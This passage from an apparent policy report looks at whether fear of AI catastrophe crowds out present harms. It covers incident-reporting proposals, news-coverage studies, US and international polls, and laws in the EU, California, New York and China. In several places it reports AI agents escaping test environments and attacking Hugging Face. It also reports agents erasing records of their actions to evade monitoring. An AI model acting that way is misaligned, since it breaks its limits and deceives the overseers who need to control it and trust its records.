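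A broader definition of safety doesn't increase the money available for it. Under a spending quota like the one Bengio and Hinton proposed, a company could meet the target by funding spam filters and do nothing about loss of control. Legislators could prevent this by setting a minimum for each kind of work, but they would then have to separate the kinds of work that the definition had combined.

### How incident reporting could serve both

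In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, published in *Time*, Brauner and Chan argue that solving AI's current problems could also help to prevent extinction. An essay in *Noema* applies Marcus's worry about unreliable AI to nuclear weapons, where a flawed system could kill millions. Work on reliability would therefore help to prevent a catastrophe too.

Incident reporting is a good test of whether one rule can address both present harms and catastrophic risks, because people on each side of the debate have asked for it. Raji and her colleagues want a national system for reporting harm from AI, and Hinton and Bengio want a register of containment failures.

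Suppose a law requires AI developers to tell a regulator within 72 hours when they learn that a system has caused serious harm or has got around a safety control. The report must identify the system, describe what it did and who was affected, and explain what the company has changed. A company would have to file a report if its chatbot encouraged a teenager to harm himself, or if its agent broke out of a test, even if the agent did no damage.

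The regulator would use the two reports differently. A single breakout is enough reason to investigate, because it may reveal a weakness that a more capable model could exploit. Many present harms become visible only when someone counts the complaints. If one woman complains that a hiring program rejected her, the decision may have been fair, but 400 similar complaints about the same program would justify an audit. The regulator would have to accept reports from the public as well as from companies, because a company may not know that its program discriminates.

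Whether the rule served both concerns would depend on its details. SB 1047, which dealt only with severe harm from expensive models, would probably have required a report on the attack on Hugging Face but not on the hiring program. A rule that required proof of injury would instead miss a breakout that hurt nobody. The law would need both triggers for reporting, and would have to cover organisations that use AI as well as those that build it.

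Concern about catastrophe could still distract the regulator itself. If it had ten investigators and received a report of an escaped agent, it might assign all ten to that case and leave complaints about hiring unread. Legislators could require separate staff for each kind of report and make the regulator publish how long reports of each kind wait for an answer. Outsiders could then use those figures to judge whether fear of catastrophe was displacing work on present harms.

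## What the news media report and what the public wants

People who accept the distraction hypothesis often assume that most news about AI is about extinction. If it were, the hypothesis would be more plausible, because most people learn about AI's risks from reporters rather than by watching an AI agent break out of a test or examining a welfare office's software.

### How news sets an agenda

Agenda-setting is the news media's influence on which issues people and politicians think are important, whereas persuasion changes what they believe about an issue. For example, a newspaper that runs ten articles mocking the fear of human extinction from AI might persuade its readers that AI is harmless but still leave them thinking that the danger of AI is a major issue.

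The best-known evidence that news coverage influences which issues people consider important comes from the 1968 American presidential campaign. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which issues mattered most, and compared their answers with how much attention the news gave each issue. The two rankings matched almost perfectly. Editors might have been following their readers, so later researchers ran experiments in which they edited television news for volunteers. People who saw more stories about defence came to see defence as more important. The effect tends to be weaker for things people can observe themselves, such as prices.

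The distraction hypothesis is largely a claim about agenda-setting, but Hoes and Gilardi's headline experiments mainly tested persuasion. Participants rated how likely and how serious each harm was, but did not choose which one governments should deal with first.

### How much AI news is about extinction

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, counted the dangers that news articles mention. They searched GDELT, a database of world news, for English-language articles from January 2022 to October 2024 that used any of 41 keywords about AI, and found about 1.2 million web addresses. To exclude corporate and technical blogs, they kept only national news outlets, and of those only the ones whose politics the website Media Bias/Fact Check had rated. Of the remaining 163,314 articles, their program could collect only 42,853, or 26 percent, from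 168 outlets in 27 countries. Most of the others had disappeared or required a subscription or login.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, read the articles and picked out 32,439 that described an effect of AI, good or bad. It summarised 47,731 negative effects from 16,312 of these articles. Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 of the effects by hand, agreeing almost every time, and GPT-4o used their definitions to sort the rest. The table shows the share of the 16,312 articles that mentioned each kind of risk. The shares add up to more than 100 percent because one article can mention several kinds.

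| Kind of risk | Examples | Share of articles |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | Lost jobs, election misinformation | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | Privacy violations, discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | Over-reliance on AI, damage to mental health | 14.2% |
| Content safety | Abusive imagery, harassment | 8.3% |
| Existential | Extinction, loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environmental | Use of energy and water | 1.9% |

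Only about 1,180 of the AI articles the researchers collected, less than 3 percent, mentioned an existential risk. Economic risks alone, such as lost jobs, appeared in about a quarter of the articles that reported harm.

Existential risk ranked fifth of six categories. The researchers had started with 12 but dropped six because GPT-4o was too poor at recognising them. One of the dropped categories covered the concentration of power, which worries both Gebru and LeCun, so the table can't show how often reporters wrote about it.

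GPT-4o also made mistakes in the remaining categories. It put about 15 percent of the effects in the hand-sorted sample into a plainly wrong category, but it found at least 70 percent of the effects that belonged in each of the six. Even if it missed 30 percent of the existential effects and never applied that label by mistake, their true share would be only about 10 percent (7.2 ÷ 0.7).

The missing articles are a more serious problem, because subscription newspapers include some of the most influential, such as *The New York Times*, which broke the news of Hinton's departure from Google. The sample also has no articles from Latin America or in languages other than English.

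Counting articles also gives a passing mention the same weight as a front-page story. A few very prominent stories, many of them in the spring of 2023, may have led readers to remember extinction as a bigger part of the news than it was. An average over almost three years would hide such a burst.

The count stops in October 2024, well before the attack on Hugging Face and the executives' calls for a slower pace. Existential risk may have had a much larger share of the news in 2026. Its share would have to have grown sevenfold to match the share that societal risks had in the earlier period.

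### The same risk in left-wing and right-wing outlets

Right-wing outlets mentioned existential risk more often than left-wing ones (in 9.1 percent of their articles on harm, compared with 6.8 percent) and environmental damage less often (0.7 percent, compared with 2.4 percent). Outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check rated as least biased reported less on nearly every kind of risk. Some of the more striking figures rest on very few articles. In Oceania, for example, 23.1 percent of the articles from right-wing outlets mentioned existential risk, but the sample contained hardly any such outlets.

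In a follow-up, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), the same three researchers looked more closely at the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa over the same period. They used seven categories from a database of AI risks kept at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. When they checked GPT-4o against 300 effects sorted by hand, it did much better with these categories than with the earlier ones.

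Priorities differed between countries. Socioeconomic and environmental harm appeared in 44.6 percent of South African articles on harm and 25.1 percent of Israeli ones. British outlets wrote most about malicious use, such as disinformation and cyberattacks.

In the United States, about 20 percent of the articles mentioned failures or limitations of AI systems. That category includes chatbots that simply don't work well, so the higher figure doesn't necessarily mean more concern about dangerous AI than the 7 percent in the first study. Left-wing outlets tended to write about AI that works poorly, while right-wing outlets wrote about AI that might wipe out humanity.

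Discrimination is a clearer example of the same problem. It appeared in 36.1 percent of right-wing articles on harm and 24.9 percent of left-wing ones, but the two sides covered different complaints. Right-wing outlets objected that AI systems favoured the left, or that Google's Gemini had drawn America's founding fathers as people of colour. Left-wing outlets reported on mortgage programs that rejected applicants of colour, and on Porcha Woodruff, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition match when she was eight months pregnant. Readers of these two kinds of coverage would want nearly opposite laws.

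### Whose warnings become news

"Godfather of AI" gives reporters a quick way to explain why a source matters. Prakash's 2023 headline about Hinton's departure used the phrase, and so did Forlini's 2026 headline about LeCun's "zero concerns", so the label has helped both sides of the argument over extinction. But it mostly goes to the three winners of the 2018 Turing Award, and people known for measuring what AI gets wrong, such as Buolamwini, have no equally familiar title. Having helped to invent neural networks is good evidence of understanding how they learn, but weaker evidence of being able to predict what companies and governments will do with them.

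An open letter also suits the news well because it has a date, famous names and a text short enough to quote. The 2023 statement on extinction was a single sentence. Harm that builds up slowly has no single date to report. The Dutch benefits scandal, for example, developed for years before the government resigned.

Allaham and colleagues point out that reporters do uncover such harm, and the Dutch scandal is one of their examples. Another is COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict whether defendants would commit another crime. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had marked Black defendants as higher risk almost twice as often as white ones. The company that made COMPAS disputed the analysis. A reporter can cover an open letter in an afternoon, but an investigation like ProPublica's can take months.

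The AI Incident Database, a public record of cases in which AI caused harm, takes many of them from newspapers, so a case that no reporter notices may never be recorded. Mandatory incident reports would make the record depend less on what editors find interesting.

Company executives have long been common sources. *An Industry-Led Debate*, a 2018 study of British coverage by J. Scott Brennen and two colleagues, found that nearly 60 percent of articles about AI centred on companies' products, announcements and plans. About a third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. The figures predate ChatGPT, but they support Bender's complaint that the news treats people in the industry as the experts. Reporters now have another reason to call them, because outsiders can rarely examine unreleased models.

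### Who pays for AI journalism

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a non-profit in San Francisco, funds fellows who report on AI at established news organisations. Its donors include the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*. Tarbell also runs Transformer, the publication that objected to OpenAI deciding for itself whether to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra.

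A public dispute over the funding began after NBC News published an article in October 2025 that mentioned the Future of Life Institute. OpenAI complained that the institute was one of Tarbell's donors, and NBC added a disclosure. Talking Biz News quotes this account from Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*. It lists Bloomberg, *Time*, The Verge and the Los Angeles Times among the other outlets whose reporting Tarbell has supported. OpenAI declined to comment to Semafor. Tarbell replied that it keeps a "strict firewall" between its donors and what its fellows write.

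The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* criticizes the fellowship but concedes that the outlets check the fellows' stories as they check any others. Fact-checking should catch most false claims, but it can't correct an imbalance in which true stories get written. A donor who pays for more reporters on one subject may well get more stories on it, which would be agenda-setting even if nobody at Tarbell saw a draft.

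Technology companies have given journalism far more. Facebook and Google each committed more than $250 million over three years, Columbia Journalism Review reports, although Facebook's owner, Meta, later ended most of its arrangements. OpenAI has funded local news through the American Journalism Project. Its chief executive acknowledged that AI companies might withdraw their money. That risk could make newsrooms that rely on the money reluctant to offend the companies.

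Nobody has shown that either kind of donor changed the content of a particular article. NBC should still have disclosed the connection from the start, because readers can't account for a possible bias they don't know about.

### Too fast, according to most Americans

American polls since 2023 have found majorities in favour of slower AI development, but pollsters have worded the question differently. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reports a poll commissioned by the AI Policy Institute, a think tank. A 2025 Axios Harris poll, reported in The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025), asked people to choose between slow progress and a rush that risked mistakes. Three other polls asked whether AI is advancing too quickly. Pew Research Center published its results in *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*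 (2026), and YouGov (2026) ran a survey for *The Economist*. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes the third, by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago.

| Poll | Date | Slower, or too fast | About right | Faster, or too slow | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute (Vox) | August 2023 | 72% | – | 8% | – |
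| Axios Harris (The Daily Beast) | 2025 | 77% | Not offered | 23% | Not offered |
| Pew Research Center | 17–23 February 2026 | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| YouGov | 9–11 May 2026 | 71% | – | 2% | – |
| AP-NORC (Labow) | 24–28 September 2026 | 64% | 27% | 8% | – |

The Axios Harris question unsurprisingly produced the largest majority. It had no middle option and linked speed with mistakes, and few people want a company to rush and get things wrong.

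In February, 63 percent of people told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly, and in September, after that summer's break-ins, 64 percent told AP-NORC the same. These totals are almost equal but hard to compare, because 16 percent of Pew's respondents weren't sure. Among those who gave Pew an opinion, 75 percent thought AI was advancing too quickly, compared with about 65 percent in AP-NORC's poll. Concern might have fallen, or many undecided people might choose "about right" when a pollster doesn't offer "not sure". Only the same question asked before and after the incidents could show which explanation is right.

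Democrats and Republicans may have moved further apart on the pace of AI. In YouGov's poll of late May, 71 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In AP-NORC's September poll, the figures were 76 percent and 54 percent. President Trump rejected a slowdown between the polls, and his supporters may have followed him, but the wider gap could also reflect the pollsters' different methods. AP-NORC recruits people at random, while YouGov draws on volunteers and weights their answers.

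In October 2026, 24 percent of Republicans and 40 percent of Democrats saw a high risk of extinction from AI, according to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), even though right-wing outlets mention extinction more. The coverage data, from 2022 to 2024, may be a poor guide to what people read in 2026. But people can also see a subject often in the news and still trust a politician who dismisses it, so agenda-setting and persuasion need to be measured separately.

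### Slowing, stopping and superintelligence

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found in a September 2026 poll that most people wanted AI development slowed but not stopped. That position is closer to Amodei's than to MIRI's.

The public may view superintelligence differently from ordinary AI. On 30 October, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that more than half of American voters opposed companies building superintelligence. Someone can consistently want ordinary AI to advance more slowly and superintelligence not to be built at all, which is roughly what the Statement on Superintelligence would allow. But probably few voters have considered where ordinary AI ends and superintelligence begins, and the researchers who signed the Statement have had trouble defining that boundary themselves.

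Poll answers about AI and extinction depend heavily on wording. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports a Politico poll in which most Americans thought AI could destroy humanity. A month later, only 33 percent told ABC News and its partners that the risk of extinction was high. The same person could give both answers, because extinction can be possible without being likely. "High" is also vague, since a 5 percent chance of extinction might seem high to one person and low to another.

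### Polls outside the United States

Americans were among the most worried about AI in the 25 countries Pew surveyed in the spring of 2025. Half were more concerned than excited about its growing use, compared with a median of 34 percent across all the countries and 16 percent in South Korea. American polls may therefore be a poor guide to which international limits voters in other countries would accept.

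In Russia, Naked Science and Russian Field asked 1,800 adults online between 3 and 6 November 2026 whether fears that AI could escape human control were justified or exaggerated. Eighteen percent thought them definitely justified and 41 percent probably justified, while 31 percent thought them exaggerated. Sixty-eight percent of people over 60 thought the fears justified, compared with 49 percent of those under 30.

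The age difference is reversed in the United States. ABC News reports that 65 percent of Americans under 30 think AI is bad for society, compared with 53 percent of those aged 40 and over. The questions differ, so this doesn't prove that young Russians and young Americans disagree. Young Americans may be thinking more about finding a first job than about losing control of AI.

### Whether people put one danger first

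AP-NORC also asked Americans what their government's approach to AI should treat as important. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten people said keeping AI under human control was extremely or very important, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. If 80 percent chose each, at least 60 percent must have chosen both, so most Americans don't treat the two concerns as competing.

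People answering the AP-NORC question also didn't have to choose between dangers. To learn which danger they would put first, a pollster could ask which of two AI laws Congress should pass if it had time for only one. Differing answers would reveal a conflict that the AP-NORC question couldn't show.

ABC News' poll comes a little closer to a ranking, because people rated several risks separately. Seventy-three percent saw a high risk of AI hacking into secure computers, 65 percent of many jobs disappearing, 62 percent of people losing the ability to make decisions without AI, 54 percent of increased economic inequality, and 33 percent of extinction. As in the news up to 2024, extinction comes well below more familiar dangers, though a third of the public is still a large share.

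Pollsters also set an agenda when they choose which risks and priorities to list. Neither the five risks that ABC News reports nor the six priorities that Ortutay and Sanders describe include discrimination, surveillance or abusive imagery. Discrimination appeared in 13 percent of the articles on harm that Allaham and colleagues studied. These polls can't show whether the public cares about the harms that Gebru and Buolamwini documented, because the pollsters didn't ask about them.

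Environmental damage is an exception to agenda-setting. It was by far the least reported of the six risks, yet most people in AP-NORC's poll thought that limiting it was very important. ABC News found that about two-thirds opposed building more data centres. Coverage may have increased since 2024, but people can also see data centres for themselves and may not need news coverage to think that the issue matters.

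People also distinguish between uses of AI. Pew Research Center (2025) found that most Americans are open to AI that forecasts the weather or helps develop medicines but oppose giving it a role in religion or matchmaking. This is close to Ng's view that rules should depend on how people use AI.

### What people would give up, and whom they trust

"Too fast" is an easy answer because respondents don't have to give anything up. The pollsters didn't ask how many months of delay people would accept, or whether they would still want one if it postponed a new cancer drug. Competition with China is the main argument against a slowdown, and slightly under half of AP-NORC's respondents thought it very important. Some of them presumably also think AI is advancing too quickly, but their answers can't show which concern they would put first if an American pause let Chinese companies catch up.

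ABC News found that 50 percent of respondents thought AI was good for them personally, but only 42 percent thought it was good for society. Someone who likes a chatbot might therefore support slower AI development but object to a rule that makes the chatbot less useful.

Low trust in government also makes it harder to read these polls as support for a regulator. Majorities of both parties think the federal government is doing too little to regulate AI, according to iDNES.cz's *Dvě třetiny Američanů odmítají nová datová centra*. But the University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI’s Societal Impact* reports that 67 percent have little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate it. In AP-NORC's poll, 39 percent trusted neither party to do a good job on AI.

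People trust the companies little more. In the Pew study, 59 percent had little or no confidence that they would develop AI responsibly. In May 2026 large majorities told CBS News (2026) that AI companies were encouraging people to use AI in order to gain power and replace workers. Voluntary promises are therefore unlikely to reassure the public, but a new government agency might not either. Pollsters could ask separately about an agency, an independent auditor and the courts to find out whether people doubt that rules can work or only doubt the politicians who would write them.

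## Which proposals governments have adopted

Governments have adopted mild versions of several proposals but none of the strictest ones. Developers of frontier AI must now report serious incidents in the European Union and California, for example, but they don't need a licence to train a model in either place. No government has paused frontier development or banned superintelligence. The table shows where each proposal stood in early December 2026.

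| Proposal | Main adopters | Does it bind companies? | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing institutes | Britain, the United States, Japan and others | No, companies choose to take part | None |
| Incident reporting | EU, California, New York from January 2027 | Yes | Fines |
| Independent audits | EU code of practice, White House accord | No, but following the code is one way to comply with EU law | EU checks on signatories, none for the accord |
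| Whistleblower protection | EU, California | Yes | Employees can go to court |
| Licensing | China, for some public chatbots | Yes | Regulators can block or suspend a service |
| Red lines | EU, for certain uses of AI | Yes | Fines of up to 7 percent of worldwide turnover |
| A pause or ban | No government | – | – |

### The Bletchley summit and the testing institutes

The British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The declaration that countries signed there was not binding, but the summit led to lasting institutes for AI safety. Britain turned its taskforce on frontier AI into the AI Safety Institute, the United States announced its own institute the same week, and several other countries followed. The institutes' staff test models for dangerous abilities such as hacking, sometimes before release.

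These tests resemble the outside audits that Bengio and Hinton proposed, except that they require the company's consent. Neither the British nor the American institute can make a company submit a model or stop its release. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies also made voluntary commitments to publish safety frameworks that set out which risks they would consider intolerable.

In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and to share the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

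The British and American AI safety institutes both dropped "safety" from their names in 2025 but continued to test for some of the gravest dangers. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February and stopped working on bias but still studied loss of control. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June. The Commerce Department told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, to assess foreign AI systems, and to oppose foreign rules that it considered a burden on American companies. That last task made the institute partly an advocate for the industry whose products it tests.

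*How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*, in the National Law Review, explains that the American center still depends on agreements with developers. In May 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model raised fears about hacking, the Trump administration considered requiring government clearance before companies released some frontier models. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, compared this to approving medicines, as Hinton would that autumn. The administration eventually settled for a voluntary arrangement in which intelligence agencies screen models before release, according to TVW.

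### Europe's duties for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act contains the strictest binding rules on frontier developers outside China. Its duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models to document them, publish a summary of their training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk". Its developer must also test the model, reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself and order a company to withdraw it from the European market.

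A developer can show that it complies by following a code of practice, which most leading American companies have signed. Signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and two days to report a grave disruption of critical infrastructure. They must also use independent evaluators for the riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified.

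Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $20 billion in revenue could be fined up to $600 million. A fine that large would matter to any developer, but the Commission has to discover a violation first, and it has far fewer specialists than the companies do.

### California, New York and Illinois

A year after vetoing SB 1047, California Governor Newsom signed SB 53, a milder law by the same senator. It took effect in January 2026. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law also protects safety employees who report a catastrophic danger.

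SB 53 requires no outside audit and doesn't forbid the release of a dangerous model. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.005 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion.

It is also unclear whether the law would have required OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face. Loss of control counts as an incident only if it causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring also counts, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents tried to erase the records of their actions, but the company could dispute that this showed such a risk. Under SB 1047, it would have been easier to determine whether OpenAI had to report the attack.

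New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours and creates a state office to oversee them. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million after that. The legislature had passed a stronger bill, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated the removal of that ban before signing. Illinois legislators have since passed their own frontier AI safety law, SB 315.

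As introduced in 2025, another Californian bill, SB 813, would have let the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI developers. A certified developer could have used its certificate as a defence in injury lawsuits. That defence could give companies a strong reason to accept audits, but it could also lead them to choose the most lenient certifier, and injured people could have less chance of compensation.

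The federal government intervened against Utah's HB 286, which would have required safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protection. The bill cleared a committee with no votes against it, but on 12 February 2026 the White House called it "an unfixable bill", and it died in the state senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Its Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, then defeated a sitting senator from his own party by 69.5 to 30.5 percent, so Republican voters evidently didn't reject him for opposing the White House on AI.

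### Agreements without enforcement

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that the Associated Press described as an agreement to "self-police". Each company promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for safety. A company that breaks its promise faces no legal penalty, although its investors and customers might object. Outsiders can at least ask specific questions, such as who the auditor is and what it found.

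Four days earlier the White House had announced a dialogue with China and a channel for the two governments to alert each other to AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which match closely except that the American one uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", where the Chinese one uses "AI". Before Trump met Xi again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing models before release, according to Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026).

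Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this. If Bessent is right, the understanding goes further than the 2024 one on nuclear weapons, but nobody outside the talks can know exactly what the two men agreed to.

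The incident channel is the part most like what scientists proposed in Venice. It could keep either government from mistaking a runaway AI agent for an attack by the other. But the United States lacks the kind of national authority the Venice plan relied on, so it can warn China only about incidents that American companies report to it.

### Rules on present harms

Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned AI-made child sexual abuse material and AI-made intimate imagery of people who haven't consented. It already banned social scoring, some predictive policing and the use of AI to read emotions at work or school. These bans are the clearest red lines any government has adopted, but they cover particular uses of AI, not a model copying itself or evading shutdown.

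The law that added the imagery ban also postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. These were due to begin in August 2026, but the new dates are December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties cover AI that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or welfare benefits, and they require good data, human oversight and a risk assessment. Such measures might have helped the Dutch families whom officials wrongly accused of fraud.

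In the United States, the Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated fakes. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a complaint. California limits employers' ability to fire workers based solely on an AI system's decision. Governor Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill in 2025.

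Colorado passed a broad law against discrimination by AI in 2024. Elon Musk's xAI and the US Justice Department sued, and before any court ruled, the state replaced the law with one based mainly on giving people notice. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes a privacy group's complaint that the new version removes "many important safety and testing requirements."

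China has regulated humanlike services, such as companion chatbots, since 15 July 2026. A draft from December 2025 would have required providers to remind users to take a break after two hours, get a guardian's consent before offering emotional companionship to children, and have a person take over the conversation when a user mentioned suicide. American families have had to seek such protections through lawsuits after a death. China also requires companies to pass a security assessment and register many public chatbots before launch. This is the closest measure to a licence in the table, but officials use it largely to control political content, so it is a poor model for people who want licences to prevent catastrophes.

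### Whether one concern crowded out the other

If fear of catastrophe had displaced concern about present harms, one would expect rules on frontier models to have advanced while rules on discrimination or abuse stalled. This partly happened in Europe, where the Commission began enforcing duties on the most capable models in August 2026, but duties on hiring and welfare systems did not take effect that month as scheduled.

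The Commission blamed the delay in the AI Act's high-risk duties on technical standards that weren't ready, and industry had been lobbying for relief from the whole Act. The law that postponed those duties also banned abusive imagery. The delay might have happened even without warnings about extinction.

The American record fits the hypothesis less well. Congress has passed a binding law on intimate images but nothing comparable on frontier AI. On 3 December Trump signed another law, which requires new data centres to plan how they will pay for the extra electricity they need (Neenan, 2026, *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects*). The Trump administration fought Colorado's law on discrimination and Utah's on frontier risk within months of each other. When rules on present harms lost ground, it was usually because of opposition to AI rules in general.

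A bipartisan draft law in the House of Representatives is the best example of how displacement could happen. In June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan proposed national safety duties for frontier developers in exchange for a three-year freeze on state laws about how companies build AI. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the freeze would have covered a Californian law on disclosing training data and parts of another on watermarks. Gebru, Bender and their co-authors had asked for both measures in 2023. The draft, though meant largely to prevent catastrophe, would therefore have suspended protections against present harm.

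Groups on both sides of the debate jointly resisted such a bargain. A letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, published by ARI (2026), asked for binding safety standards, mandatory independent audits and no weakening of state laws. Its signatories included the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety's political arm, as well as Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and Public Citizen. The letter is mainly about catastrophic risk and mentions whistleblower protection and rules on children's chatbots only in a closing list of "other important measures". A critic like Gebru might take that as evidence that the priorities of the groups focused on catastrophic risk came first.

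### Appeals, incidents and lobbying

Researchers' influence is easiest to trace where they helped write the rules. Bengio chaired one of the groups that drafted the safety part of the EU's code of practice. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed the bill, to help lead an expert group on frontier AI. The group's report recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and Wiener based SB 53 on these recommendations.

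It is much harder to show that an open letter changed a policy. Britain announced the Bletchley summit on 7 June 2023, eight days after the statement on extinction risk. The statement may well have helped, but ministers had already set up their taskforce on frontier AI, and ChatGPT had drawn the attention of both researchers and politicians. The letters with the largest demands have had the fewest visible results.

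Legislators do repeat what researchers tell them. On 2 December 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders called AI a national emergency and quoted Hinton, Bengio and Anthropic's Evan Hubinger. "I am not an expert. But I do listen to the experts," he said, according to Yeni Şafak's *Sanders calls artificial intelligence ‘a national emergency’ in Senate speech*. The researchers' warnings gave him an argument and some authority, but he had criticized large technology companies long before he took up superintelligence.

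Incidents have sometimes had a clearer effect. The Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the AI Act contained no ban on intimate imagery. Around New Year, people began using Grok to undress women in images, and by July the law included a ban, most likely because of the scandal.

The attack on Hugging Face probably raised the pressure to vote on AI legislation, but it can't have prompted the reporting duties and audits proposed by Obernolte and Trahan, which were already in their June draft. When they introduced the safety part of that draft as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, a co-sponsor, Erin Houchin, said in a statement published by Trahan's office that an AI system had escaped its developer's test environment "just this week". In September, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders to hold a vote on their own AI bill, according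 to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). By early December, the pressure had not produced a law.

The technology industry has been better at weakening rules than at preventing them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI laws, although many technology companies had wanted the ban. Trump then ordered the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court and threatened to withhold broadband money from states whose laws his administration found onerous. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law although the industry had asked for a veto. The companies and the president largely want the same things, so nobody can say how much of his policy is due to their lobbying.

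### AI in the November 2026 midterms

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. The political network Leading the Future, which wants light federal AI rules, had spent at least $54 million, and Public First, a network that wants strict ones and has Anthropic's support, had spent more than $63 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

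Forty-one of the 48 congressional candidates backed by Leading the Future won, or 85 percent, with two races still undecided at the time of the count. Ten of Public First's 17 won, or 59 percent. The comparison is weak evidence of either network's power, because Leading the Future gave money to many candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway.

Leading the Future and Public First competed most directly in the June primary for a Manhattan congressional seat, where Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act, was a candidate. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him. Bores lost, so money can't have been the whole explanation. Leading the Future also lost some support because of its victory, as OpenAI's Greg Brockman dropped a planned $25 million donation after his own employees protested.

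Leading the Future's advertisements often didn't mention AI. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) reported in February that the network chose subjects voters already cared about, such as jobs and immigration. A win for one of its candidates therefore doesn't show that voters wanted light regulation. Its candidates also may not vote as it hopes. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of those it helped most, called for federal guardrails.

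*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters said in an NBC exit poll that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. But days before the election, *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reported that voters did not rank AI high among the issues deciding their votes. People may say an issue mattered when a pollster names it, even if they wouldn't have raised it themselves. The exit poll combined AI with data centres, so a voter angry about electricity bills and a voter afraid of extinction could have given the same answer. The poll also can't show how many people would have voted differently if AI had not come up.

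Some legislators who wrote AI laws won House seats in the election, including Wiener and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's law.

### Federal bills in December 2026

*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Congress had still not passed a comprehensive AI law as of 2 December. Bills that don't pass before the new Congress meets in January lapse, and their sponsors have to reintroduce them.

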